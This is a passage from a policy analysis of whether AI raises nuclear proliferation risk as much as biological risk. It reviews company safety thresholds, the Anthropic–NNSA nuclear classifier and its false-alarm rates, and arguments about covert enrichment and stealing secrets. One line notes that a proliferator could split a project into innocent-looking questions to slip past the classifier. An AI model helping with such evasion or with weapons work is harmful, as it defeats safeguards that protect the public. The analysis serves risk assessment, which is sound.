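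He also covers AI in less detail than centrifuges. He mentions that AI could help design centrifuge parts quickly, but mostly discusses its use in finding secret programmes, where results so far have been mixed. In one pilot study, software that searched news articles missed known proliferation risks. He says little about language models as advisers, so his doubts about them rest largely on how earlier technologies fared.

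Allison and Herzog reply that those technologies were mostly hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is already in everyday use. They also expect AI to pass on some of the tacit knowledge whose absence held earlier programmes back. AI does have an advantage over Khan's blueprints here, because an engineer can ask a model why a part has a certain shape. Nobody has published a test of whether the answers would be good enough.

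This reply covers diffusion well and adoption partly, but integration much less. Officials who use chatbots every day may still work in a programme with rival departments and a leader who punishes bad news. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same teams or even institutions. Aum's experience with the mice suggests that a badly run programme can fail to use good information.

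The two sides differ most over whether governments will restore the balance each time a new route to the bomb appears. Montgomery expects them to do so by tightening controls, as they did after the discoveries in Iraq and the exposure of Khan. Allison and Herzog agree that governments respond after a crisis, but doubt that they will respond fast enough when AI improves every few months and inspection agencies take years to adopt a new tool. AI companies could shorten the delay, since they can see suspicious requests to the models they run, much as intelligence agencies watched Khan's shipments. But the companies can't see requests to an open-weight model running on a government's own computers.

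Montgomery is probably right that AI will not make a weak nuclear programme succeed. His argument is less reassuring about latent states, many of which have the industry and competent institutions that Khan's customers lacked.

### Biological weapons programmes run by states

State biological programmes increase biological risk relative to nuclear risk. Nearly all the actors who could build a nuclear weapon are states, but both states and smaller groups, including terrorists, could make a biological weapon.

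A state laboratory can also make better use of AI than a novice can. It has trained staff, equipment and perhaps its own secret data, so it can test what a model proposes and correct the mistakes. The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted thought state programmes designing new agents were among those likely to gain most. They also listed weakening norms and a revival of state programmes among the forces shaping the field. The number of such programmes is unknown because governments hide them.

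Governments have reasons for restraint that a doomsday cult lacks, including a population to protect and a fear of retaliation. Bajema and Zarka expect authoritarian governments to be more interested in repression at home and covert operations than in mass destruction. The greater danger may be that an agent escapes from a military site, as happened at Sverdlovsk, or that scientists take their skills or samples elsewhere. A contagious agent could spread far beyond the site.

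If states are the main beneficiaries, the refusals built into commercial chatbots offer less protection than their developers hope, because a government can run an open-weight model or train its own.

### The dispute over intent

Most people who could make a weapon of mass destruction do not want one. Bajema and Zarka think the debate about AI and biology has exaggerated the danger by neglecting this. Guns and ordinary explosives are easier to get, use and control, and most violent groups stay with methods they know. Information on how to do biological harm has become easier to find over the past three decades, yet few groups have moved from interest to action. On this view, a serious assessment has to specify which actors would want which weapons, and why.

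The record of past warnings supports skepticism about mass-casualty terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, but none came.

But rare intent becomes more dangerous as more people acquire the means. In simple terms:

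expected attackers = people able to attack × share who want to

Suppose one person in a million would release a contagious agent if they could. If 30,000 people have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI raises the number of capable people to 3 million, the expected number rises to 3, even though nobody has become more malicious. It would stay at 0.03 only if the share of willing people were a hundred times smaller in the larger group.

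The share of capable people who would attempt such an attack might be somewhat smaller or larger with AI. During years of scientific training, colleagues have a chance to notice a dangerous person, and someone who relied on AI would escape that scrutiny. But AI also helps people plan conventional attacks, which could make those familiar methods even more attractive. The number of people AI could make capable is just as uncertain, because laboratory trials so far give little sign that it has enabled novices to carry out such an attack.

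The weapons a group chooses can also depend on what it is able to make. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a vast scale, tried several weapons and used the one that worked. After its biological weapons failed, its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into pursuing weapons that would not work. If biological weapons had looked practical to him, he would presumably have kept using them. A group's past preference for bombs therefore partly reflects its abilities, and could change if AI made other weapons easier.

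A larger pool of knowledgeable people matters much less for nuclear terrorism, since they would all lack fissile material. Experts have still disagreed about how serious the threat is. Jenkins and Lauder took opposite sides in *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years* (2016). Lauder, a former director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argued that the threat was growing and that governments should prepare for it now.

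Lack of intent has probably limited nuclear proliferation among states more than lack of ability has. Montgomery attributes the early end of nuclear weapons work in Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany largely to a lack of clear motivation, and says the same of more advanced efforts in Brazil and Argentina. AI that made a bomb easier to build would have changed little for a government that did not want one.

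That restraint may be weakening. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that nuclear weapons are becoming prominent again in several regions, and competition over AI could itself give states new motives to seek them. In Allison and Herzog's model, two or three states that have so far held back could start secret programmes once these become easy enough to hide. That would be a large shift, since their calculation includes only about ten latent states.

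## How AI companies and governments rank the threats

Several leading AI companies have written the common view into their safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger model safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic used to set thresholds for all four types of CBRN weapons and now set them only for biological and chemical ones, though the documents they publish to comply with the law still cover nuclear weapons. They based the change on both evidence about the danger and limits on what a private company can test.

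### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category. A model reached the "high" level if it let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. OpenAI was already more worried about biological and chemical weapons, because their material requirements were "not as onerous".

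OpenAI did examine nuclear risk under that framework. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The company concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons, but acknowledged that it could not assess some steps without classified information.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "high" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. The framework moved nuclear and radiological capability to a research category, where OpenAI promises to study the threat and develop tests but sets no threshold. Chemical capability is still tracked partly because OpenAI groups it with biological capability. OpenAI prioritizes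 biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both kinds of weapon.

A capability must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. The framework does not score nuclear weapons against each one, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence discussed so far.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does nuclear uplift meet it? |
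|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path by which AI could lead to severe harm | Yes for a latent state that saves time or hides its work; barely for a group without fissile material |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | No, at least with public information |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes |
| Net new | An outcome that the same actor could not achieve, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Unproven: states built bombs without AI, but AI might help one that lacks specialists |
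| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that is immediate or that nobody can feasibly repair | Yes if someone uses the weapon; less clearly if a state only acquires it, since South Africa gave its weapons up |

Measurability is the only criterion that nuclear uplift clearly fails. This failure is a poor guide to danger, because a risk can be large even if a company has no way to measure it. Failing the "net new" criterion would be much more reassuring, since it would mean that AI adds little to what people could already do. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards, so a threat can stay off the list because the tests for it are immature.

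OpenAI does give reasons that concern the danger itself. It says that a working nuclear weapon requires classified, hard-to-get expertise and information, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its models are supposed to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and it tests whether they do.

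OpenAI's description of nuclear risk fits states better than its "high" biological threshold does, since that threshold concerns novices who make known threats. The nuclear entry concerns a model that could significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, without anyone detecting it. Speed and concealment are what a latent state would most want from AI. But OpenAI has not said how much of either would oblige it to act, only that it might strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

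Within this research category, OpenAI prioritizes nuclear weapons over radiological ones because they could do much more harm. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons, so ranking the two by measured uplift would reverse that order.

### Why nuclear weapons came back in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, which again covers all four types of weapon. It includes nuclear weapons because new legal requirements list them. OpenAI (2026) describes the document as explaining how the company's practices fit those requirements, and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

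California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the ways it lists that a model could do this is by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

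The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists four such risks: CBRN, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four. Its definition of CBRN risk includes both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the harm they can do.

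The legal definition also covers much smaller attacks than OpenAI's definition does. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway seriously injured more than 50 people, so it would probably count under California's law but not under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

The law made OpenAI name the nuclear risk, but the new document otherwise changes little for nuclear weapons. It sorts models into three tiers of CBRN capability. A model reaches the middle tier by helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the top tier's examples of dangerous agents are biological. OpenAI sets no threshold for nuclear help in any tier. It writes that it builds safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats, and repeats its earlier reasons almost word for word.

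Anthropic makes the same division. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with the California law, covers all four types of weapon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be.

Anthropic proposes a still narrower list for future laws. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US government, would require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic chose these because AI could plausibly cause them in the near term and the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, although Anthropic recommends a general definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. Anthropic expects the list to change as understanding improves.

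### How Anthropic dropped its nuclear threshold

Until early 2026, the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered all four types of weapon, as the May 2025 version shows. According to the company's report on activating its stronger safeguards, one threshold applied to models that could significantly assist people with basic technical backgrounds. Another applied to models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and Anthropic (2026) dates it to March 2025 in its history of the policy. This second threshold addressed state proliferation more directly than anything in OpenAI's tracked categories.

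In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. These formally concerned all CBRN weapons, including nuclear ones, but Anthropic explains that it first focused its tests and safeguards on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. Nuclear weapons had little to do with the decision to activate the protections.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and limited the weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a threshold for novices. A model now meets the threshold for more capable actors if it could replace the scarce experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The policy describes such an actor as a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs,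 which is far less than a nuclear programme would need.

The policy still covers state weapons programmes in one part, a threshold for automated research. The threshold applies to models that could replace or greatly accelerate large teams of top scientists, and Anthropic gives energy and weapons development as examples of fields where this could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to come early.

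Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, explains how the company chooses threats. It looks for:

- high potential damage combined with high likelihood;
- a clear role for AI beyond what other technologies already contribute;
- scenarios that are believable in the light of history;
- other considerations, such as whether work on one threat helps with others and whether early warning is hard to get.

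Nuclear proliferation fits Anthropic's criteria well on damage and on history, since nine states have the weapons. It fits less well on AI's role, which nobody has measured publicly, and on the need for prevention, because nuclear programmes usually give more warning than biological ones. Anthropic's criteria are therefore better evidence about danger than OpenAI's measurability test, but a reader can't check how Anthropic applied them to nuclear proliferation, which it left out. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the August edition as covering the same areas: autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

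Companies can fail to apply safeguards even to the threats they rank highest. Anthropic disclosed in the August report that its blocking classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### The other companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and the table compares six of them. The Meta, Amazon and Microsoft entries describe those companies' February 2025 policies.

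| Company | Version | Weapons with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Chemical and biological |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical |
| Meta | February 2025 | Chemical and biological |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | CBRN as one group |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN as one group |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN as one group |

The companies are evenly split on whether to exclude nuclear weapons, so excluding them is not an industry standard. The companies also borrow from one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria and that some of its reporting follows Anthropic's.

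A company can set a threshold that covers all four weapon types and still test nuclear risk narrowly. Amazon's threshold is met if a model would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. But the nuclear scenario in the Amazon experiment by Gupta and colleagues tested only smuggling, not production or deployment.

The companies have mostly added safeguards because of biological risks. OpenAI first treated a product as "high" in biological and chemical capability when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, again as a precaution. Amazon is an exception, since it changed its model's training and filters after the radiological result.

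Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called critical capability levels. In August 2025, Google added precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for CBRN. But Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) quotes Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, as saying in July 2026 that no model had reached the critical level. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had been treating their strongest models as over their own thresholds for a year. The companies define their thresholds differently and require different amounts of proof, so this doesn't show that Google's models are safer.

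In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the framework to introduce a further set of "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. That objection applies to most of these policies, because a company can add a weapon to its voluntary list or remove one whenever it likes.

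### What governments test

Governments define the risk broadly but divide the work of testing for it. In October 2024 a White House memorandum asked the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test whether new models could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. It assigned testing for nuclear and radiological risks to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for tests covering all these weapons, and added a separate set of measures on biosecurity but no such set on nuclear proliferation.

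This division of labour affects what the public can see. The institute and its British counterpart can publish some of their results because they work partly with open science, while the NNSA works with classified information and publishes almost nothing about what models can do.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 has the same imbalance, with a section on biological and chemical risks and none on nuclear proliferation. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries nominated people to advise them, so the omission is some evidence that experts consider nuclear proliferation a lesser risk. But the report summarises published research, and there are no public trials of AI in nuclear weapon design or enrichment, so there would have been little to summarise even if the risk were serious.

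### Anthropic and the NNSA

The best-known nuclear safeguard comes from Anthropic, whose voluntary policy no longer has a nuclear threshold. The company began working with the NNSA in April 2024 because a private company can't easily assess nuclear risks alone. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that they could share it outside the classified system.

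Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the two tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. The classifier made all its mistakes on dangerous prompts, so:

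share of dangerous prompts = 3.8% / 5.2% ≈ 73%

About three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, but nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as roughly 4%.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

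Anthropic found some false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is a useful check but a limited one, because the testers wrote deliberately alarming prompts, while a careful proliferator would split a project into innocent-looking engineering questions.

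Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, dismissed the project as security theatre in *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude's data contained no nuclear secrets, the NNSA's failure to extract any would not show that its questions were thorough. In her view, a classifier built on that inconclusive test and on common nuclear knowledge would fall well short of real nuclear protection. She also objected to giving lightly regulated companies access to sensitive national security information, and thought such announcements encourage people to believe chatbots can do things they can't.

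Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, aims to prepare for future risks. It said that working with the NNSA lets it assess its models properly and build safeguards against misuse.

Khlaaf is right that the project is not evidence that Claude was dangerous. Her argument about training data supports a low estimate of nuclear uplift, and Bajema and Zarka reasoned similarly. It is weaker as an objection to the classifier, because detecting an attempt to build a weapon can be useful even if the model would give poor answers. Her argument also applies best to secret design details. A model does not need those to help with ordinary engineering, hiding purchases or finding flaws in a plant's software.

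### Three reasons for one ranking

Companies give nuclear weapons less attention for three different reasons, and they tend to give them together. OpenAI's short explanation contains all three.

One reason for ranking nuclear risk lower is that the danger itself appears smaller, because fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get and AI does not supply them. Participants in the Frontier Model Forum's workshops reached the same view about materials. This argument is strongest for terrorist groups and weakest for latent states, which could build a weapon but have not, and which company policies now hardly mention.

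Another reason a company has no nuclear threshold is a lack of expertise and clearance. AI companies can hire virologists, buy laboratory tests and publish the results, but they can't do the same with warhead design. That would be true even if their models were extremely helpful to a weapons programme.

Companies also defer to governments, which have the classified information, the laboratories and the legal responsibility. That may be sensible, but it means the public can't see the assessment. It also works only if the government tests every important model, and the NNSA has no testing access to a foreign company's model unless that company cooperates or releases the weights.

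Commercial interest probably does not explain the ranking. Anthropic loses paying customers in research and medicine because of strict biological safeguards, so it has a reason to play down biological risk, but it has not done so. It would lose far fewer customers from nuclear safeguards because conversations about nuclear topics are rare.

Anthropic dropped its nuclear threshold in February 2026, almost two years after the NNSA began testing its models. This is slight, indirect evidence that the tests found nothing alarming, because dropping the threshold would have been a strange response if they had. But the company may have decided that nuclear weapons were the government's job, and it has released several much stronger models since then.

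## The case that nuclear proliferation risk is underrated

Anthropic and OpenAI dropped their nuclear thresholds partly because they could not test for the danger. Some analysts think the danger is greater than the companies' policies suggest. They argue that AI could replace scarce specialists, hide production, help thieves or give governments new reasons to want a bomb. Critics of the biological warnings add that if researchers have exaggerated the biological risk, the nuclear risk is closer to it than it appears.

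### Replacing part of the design team

Allison and Herzog make the boldest claim about expertise. In their worst case, the most advanced AI models could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years, mainly by supplying tacit knowledge.

Proponents of this view cite the general scientific ability of AI models, not any test on weapons work. In 2025 they cited new proofs and chemical reaction mechanisms that models had produced to answer sceptics who thought models could only repeat existing science. Models have become much stronger at mathematics and science since then, so that scepticism is now hard to defend. But weapons work also needs data. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable expected AI to automate nuclear research in areas with a lot of data, such as simulations of explosions and of how warheads age, but most of that data belongs to states that already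 have nuclear weapons.

Faster design saves time only if design is what holds a programme up. A state can design a weapon while it produces the material, so:

time to a weapon = the longer of (material time, design time) + assembly time

The table uses invented figures, in months, and supposes that AI cuts design time to a third.

| | Material | Design | Assembly | Total without AI | Total with AI |
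|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with no nuclear industry | 60 | 36 | 3 | 63 | 63 |
| Country with a stock of enriched uranium | 2 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 9 |

The first country gains nothing because it is still waiting for its fissile material. It would gain only if AI also helped it build its plants faster. The second country finishes a year earlier. The argument therefore applies only to states that have fissile material or can produce it quickly.

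Even those states may not be short of designers. The Jerusalem Post quotes the IAEA's Rafael Grossi as saying that about 30 countries could have nuclear weapons, judging by their technical development, but only nine do. On that count, about 21 countries could build them and have chosen not to. Iran resembles the second country in the table, but it lacks industry, which an AI design team would not rebuild. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* reports Grossi's view in November 2025 that Iran still had the knowledge and material for a few weapons but would need time to rebuild its industrial base.

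### Making production smaller and harder to see

A second argument challenges the common view more directly because it concerns the production of fissile material. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. Several were seriously concerned that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret.

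Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds parts layer by layer from a digital file. Besides replacing imports, it could reduce the need for conspicuous factories, according to Allison and Herzog. Some of the specialists suggested that AI could discover new small-scale enrichment methods that are hard to observe. AI could speed up that research by helping to plan experiments and identifying dead ends early.

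A bomb programme can be small because it needs much less enrichment than a nuclear power industry. According to Shaw and colleagues, a typical 1,000-megawatt power reactor needs about 100,000 or more separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) every year, many times what a single bomb requires. A plant too small to be commercially useful could therefore supply a small arsenal. Enrichment had already become cheaper, less energy-intensive and easier to hide without AI.

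The evidence that AI will take this further is weak. Shaw and colleagues report a range of opinions, and their interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons programme. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed expected 3D printing and robotics to bring only incremental gains, mainly for non-nuclear parts. They doubted that these technologies would be much use for the most sensitive components, such as a weapon's plutonium core.

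Shrinking a plant also has a cost for the state that hides it:

years of enrichment = separative work needed / plant's yearly capacity

With the same type of machine, a plant a tenth of the size takes ten times as long to produce the same amount of material. For example, a large plant might finish in one year with a 20% chance of discovery. A small plant that takes ten years, with a 5% chance of discovery each year, would have about a 40% chance overall (1 - 0.95¹⁰). AI would have to make the machines more productive, or much harder to find, before the smaller plant was less likely to be discovered.

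Easier enrichment would have consequences beyond the first programme to succeed. Shaw and colleagues warn that it would also undermine nuclear forensics, because bomb material could come from more places.

Today's thermonuclear weapons need fissile material because they use a fission explosion to set off fusion. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could help nuclear-armed states develop a warhead that uses fusion alone, which no country is known to have built. They expect the established nuclear powers to pursue it, so it would not soon help a newcomer, but it is the clearest case in which much stronger AI could remove the usual bottleneck of obtaining fissile material.

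### Stealing secrets and material

Nuclear secrets are easier to steal than nuclear material, and AI is already good at some of the skills needed to steal them. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is good at finding unknown security flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the leading systems of May 2026 as able to write and debug software and to help users plan multi-step operations, though unevenly. It warns that a system that helps defenders find weaknesses may also help attackers exploit them faster.

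Commercial AI models aren't trained on classified data, so stolen data could make AI more useful for weapon design. Bajema and Zarka point out that a developing state that acquired such data could use AI to refine its designs. It could, for example, retrain an open-weight model on stolen files. An assessment that considers hacking and design help separately would miss this risk.

Stolen or donated designs did surprisingly little to speed up the Soviet and Pakistani programmes. An AI model that could answer questions about such designs might help more than the designs alone, but nobody has published a test of this.

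Stealing nuclear material still requires someone to enter a site or work there. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear facilities also isolate critical digital systems from outside networks. AI might be more useful for targeting staff. The Forum's experts worried that it could produce convincing false messages and help attackers find insiders to exploit.

The information needed to target staff has become much easier to get. People once had to request many records about nuclear sites and piece them together by hand, but much of this material is now online. Shaw and colleagues add that a smartphone can exchange as many as 200 fields of data with a mobile phone tower, and that data brokers may later sell some of this data. They fear that adversaries could use AI to single out people with nuclear responsibilities for deception, harassment or extortion. They focus mainly on the people who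 run nuclear arsenals, but the same methods could work against guards and technicians at civilian sites.

This is the only one of the nuclear arguments in which terrorists would not need to produce fissile material. Its supporters have little evidence so far, and the Forum reports no measurements of AI's performance against nuclear security. Defenders can also use the same tools. Based on its roundtable, the Federation listed searching for software flaws among the lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear systems. AI probably helps more with stealing nuclear secrets, which mainly benefits states, than with stealing material.

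### Giving states a reason to want the bomb

AI could also increase proliferation without helping anyone build a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that advances in AI could upset the balance of power between states, especially if they lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government that cannot match a rival's AI might seek nuclear weapons, which have a long record of protecting weak states from strong ones.

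Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, specialists in technology and national security, described that record in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Winter-Levy said that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. He expects nuclear weapons to limit even a country with far better AI, as long as its opponent could still retaliate after an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

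Some advice to governments already reflects this. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that nuclear-armed middle powers maintain their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, because it would give them leverage if the United States were heading for global dominance. A country without nuclear weapons could easily conclude that it should get some, but none of these authors identifies a government that has reached that conclusion because of AI.

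Interest in nuclear weapons does seem to be growing for other reasons. In The Jerusalem Post, Grossi says that conflict and instability are leading more countries to consider them, and that the question is being debated in Poland, South Korea and Japan. All three are US allies, so doubts about American protection plausibly explain part of this interest. An adversary's AI could deepen those doubts by making the United States look less able or less willing to defend its allies.

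For a latent state, a change in motive could matter more than any technical help. Suppose that each of Grossi's 21 capable countries has a 0.5% chance a year of trying to build a bomb, the rate Allison and Herzog assume for a smaller group of about ten, and that half of all attempts succeed:

21 × 0.005 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05 new nuclear states a year

That is about one every 19 years. Perfect technical help could at most double that rate, by making every attempt succeed. Fear of a rival's AI would also double it if it raised each country's chance of trying from 0.5% to 1%, and greater fear could raise the rate further, with no comparable limit. A stronger motive would not make fissile material easier to produce, but these countries could produce it if they were determined enough.

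The best objection is that a new arsenal may not give a frightened government the protection it wants. Deterrence depends on weapons that would survive a first strike, and a country with a handful of warheads and no missile submarines might lose all its warheads in one. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm its rivals, which would make a small arsenal even less reliable. The rival's AI would also keep improving while the country built its bomb.

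Governments also have alternatives to nuclear weapons. Forethought advises middle powers to make themselves necessary to countries with powerful AI by building factories, robots and semiconductor plants. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, points out that a desperate state could turn to other deterrents, including an engineered biological weapon. Fear of AI could therefore increase demand for biological weapons too, so it would not necessarily narrow the gap between nuclear and biological risk.

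### What secrecy may hide

Public research may also underestimate nuclear risk because it is largely limited to topics that can be studied without classified information. The Frontier Model Forum left weapons development out of its workshops partly because progress there would have required such information. That was a practical choice for an industry group, but it excluded the stages at which AI might help a state most.

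Much of the research on misuse is about what a beginner could do with a chatbot, which is a poor guide to what an enrichment engineer could do with one. Allison and Herzog found little systematic research on how language models might help nuclear weapons spread, since most work on AI and nuclear risk is about command systems and escalation. Bajema and Zarka write that nuclear experts could become dangerously complacent because nuclear technology changes more slowly than AI.

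This argument is a good reason to be uncertain, but a poor reason to think the risk is high, since officials might withhold reassuring test results as well as alarming ones. To see how much their silence reveals, suppose there is a 10% chance that current models are dangerous for nuclear work. Suppose also that officials would never announce a dangerous result but would announce a harmless one 20% of the time. If they say nothing, the chance of danger becomes:

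(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12%

Silence raises the estimate from 10% to only 12%. If officials never announced any results, it would not change the estimate at all.

Bajema and Zarka's complaint that biology gets too much attention also supports this case less than it seems to. Their main example of a neglected nuclear danger is the use of AI in early warning and targeting by states that already have nuclear weapons. That may be a serious problem, but it does not show that AI helps new states get the bomb.

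Because state programmes are secret, evidence about them may arrive too late to be useful. *Converging Risks* advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will come in time for them to change course. They can expect a steady supply of published trials in biology, but for nuclear weapons the first public evidence might be the discovery of a secret plant or a test explosion. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants governments to be able to check claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies that make it.

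### If biological risk is overstated

Critics of the biological warnings can argue that biological risk is lower than the warnings suggest, which would narrow its gap with nuclear risk even if nuclear risk is no higher than assumed. They can cite the Active Site trial, in which AI did not help beginners finish the core laboratory tasks, and Bajema and Zarka's argument that few attackers want biological weapons.

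The effect on the comparison could be large. In GovAI's scenario, described earlier, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year through biological attacks. If AI also added 300 a year through nuclear proliferation, an invented figure, the biological risk would be 40 times the nuclear one. If the true biological figure were a tenth of GovAI's, the ratio would fall to 4 with no change in the nuclear risk.

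However, many of the reasons for doubting biological uplift also apply to nuclear uplift. Models make mistakes that beginners can't spot, much practical skill is hard to put into words, and few people want to cause mass death. If those doubts also cut the nuclear figure from 300 to 30, the ratio returns to 40. The gap narrows only because of doubts specific to biology, such as the difficulty of keeping organisms alive and the impossibility of aiming a contagious agent.

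The critics' evidence is also strongest for beginners and for models that are now more than a year old. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, trained biologists made fewer critical errors with a newer model than with an older one. The case for a lower estimate is therefore much stronger for untrained individuals than for a team with a laboratory.

### Which arguments change the ranking

The table sorts the arguments by what they would change and for whom. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

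| Argument | Does it overcome the need for fissile material? | Effect on the ranking now | Effect with much stronger AI or robotics | Does it apply to terrorists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces designers and engineers | Only for states that have material or can soon make it | Small, for a few latent states | Large for those states | No |
| Production becomes smaller and easier to hide | Yes, if the technology works | None demonstrated | Could reverse the ranking for states | Very unlikely |
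| AI helps steal secrets or material | Secrets no, material possibly | Small and uncertain | Moderate | Yes, for material |
| AI makes states want the bomb | No, but it gives them a reason to pay for it | None demonstrated, but potentially large | Large if AI makes power very unequal | No |
| Secrecy hides the risk | No | More uncertainty, same ranking | More uncertainty | Hardly |
| Biological risk is overstated | Not relevant | Narrows the gap, mostly for beginners | Weakens as AI improves | Yes |

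None of these arguments reverses the ranking today. The doubts about biological uplift narrow the gap most, because they rest on published trials, while the nuclear arguments rest mostly on expert opinion and inference.

Much stronger AI would increase biological risk as well as nuclear risk, so it would not necessarily make nuclear risk relatively more important. Bajema and Zarka expect commercial technology to overlap with weapons work most in biology and chemistry and much less in the nuclear field. Companies have good reasons to build robots that can run a biology laboratory, but few have any reason to build one that can run a secret enrichment plant. Better robotics would therefore probably widen the gap between the biological and nuclear risks from terrorists.

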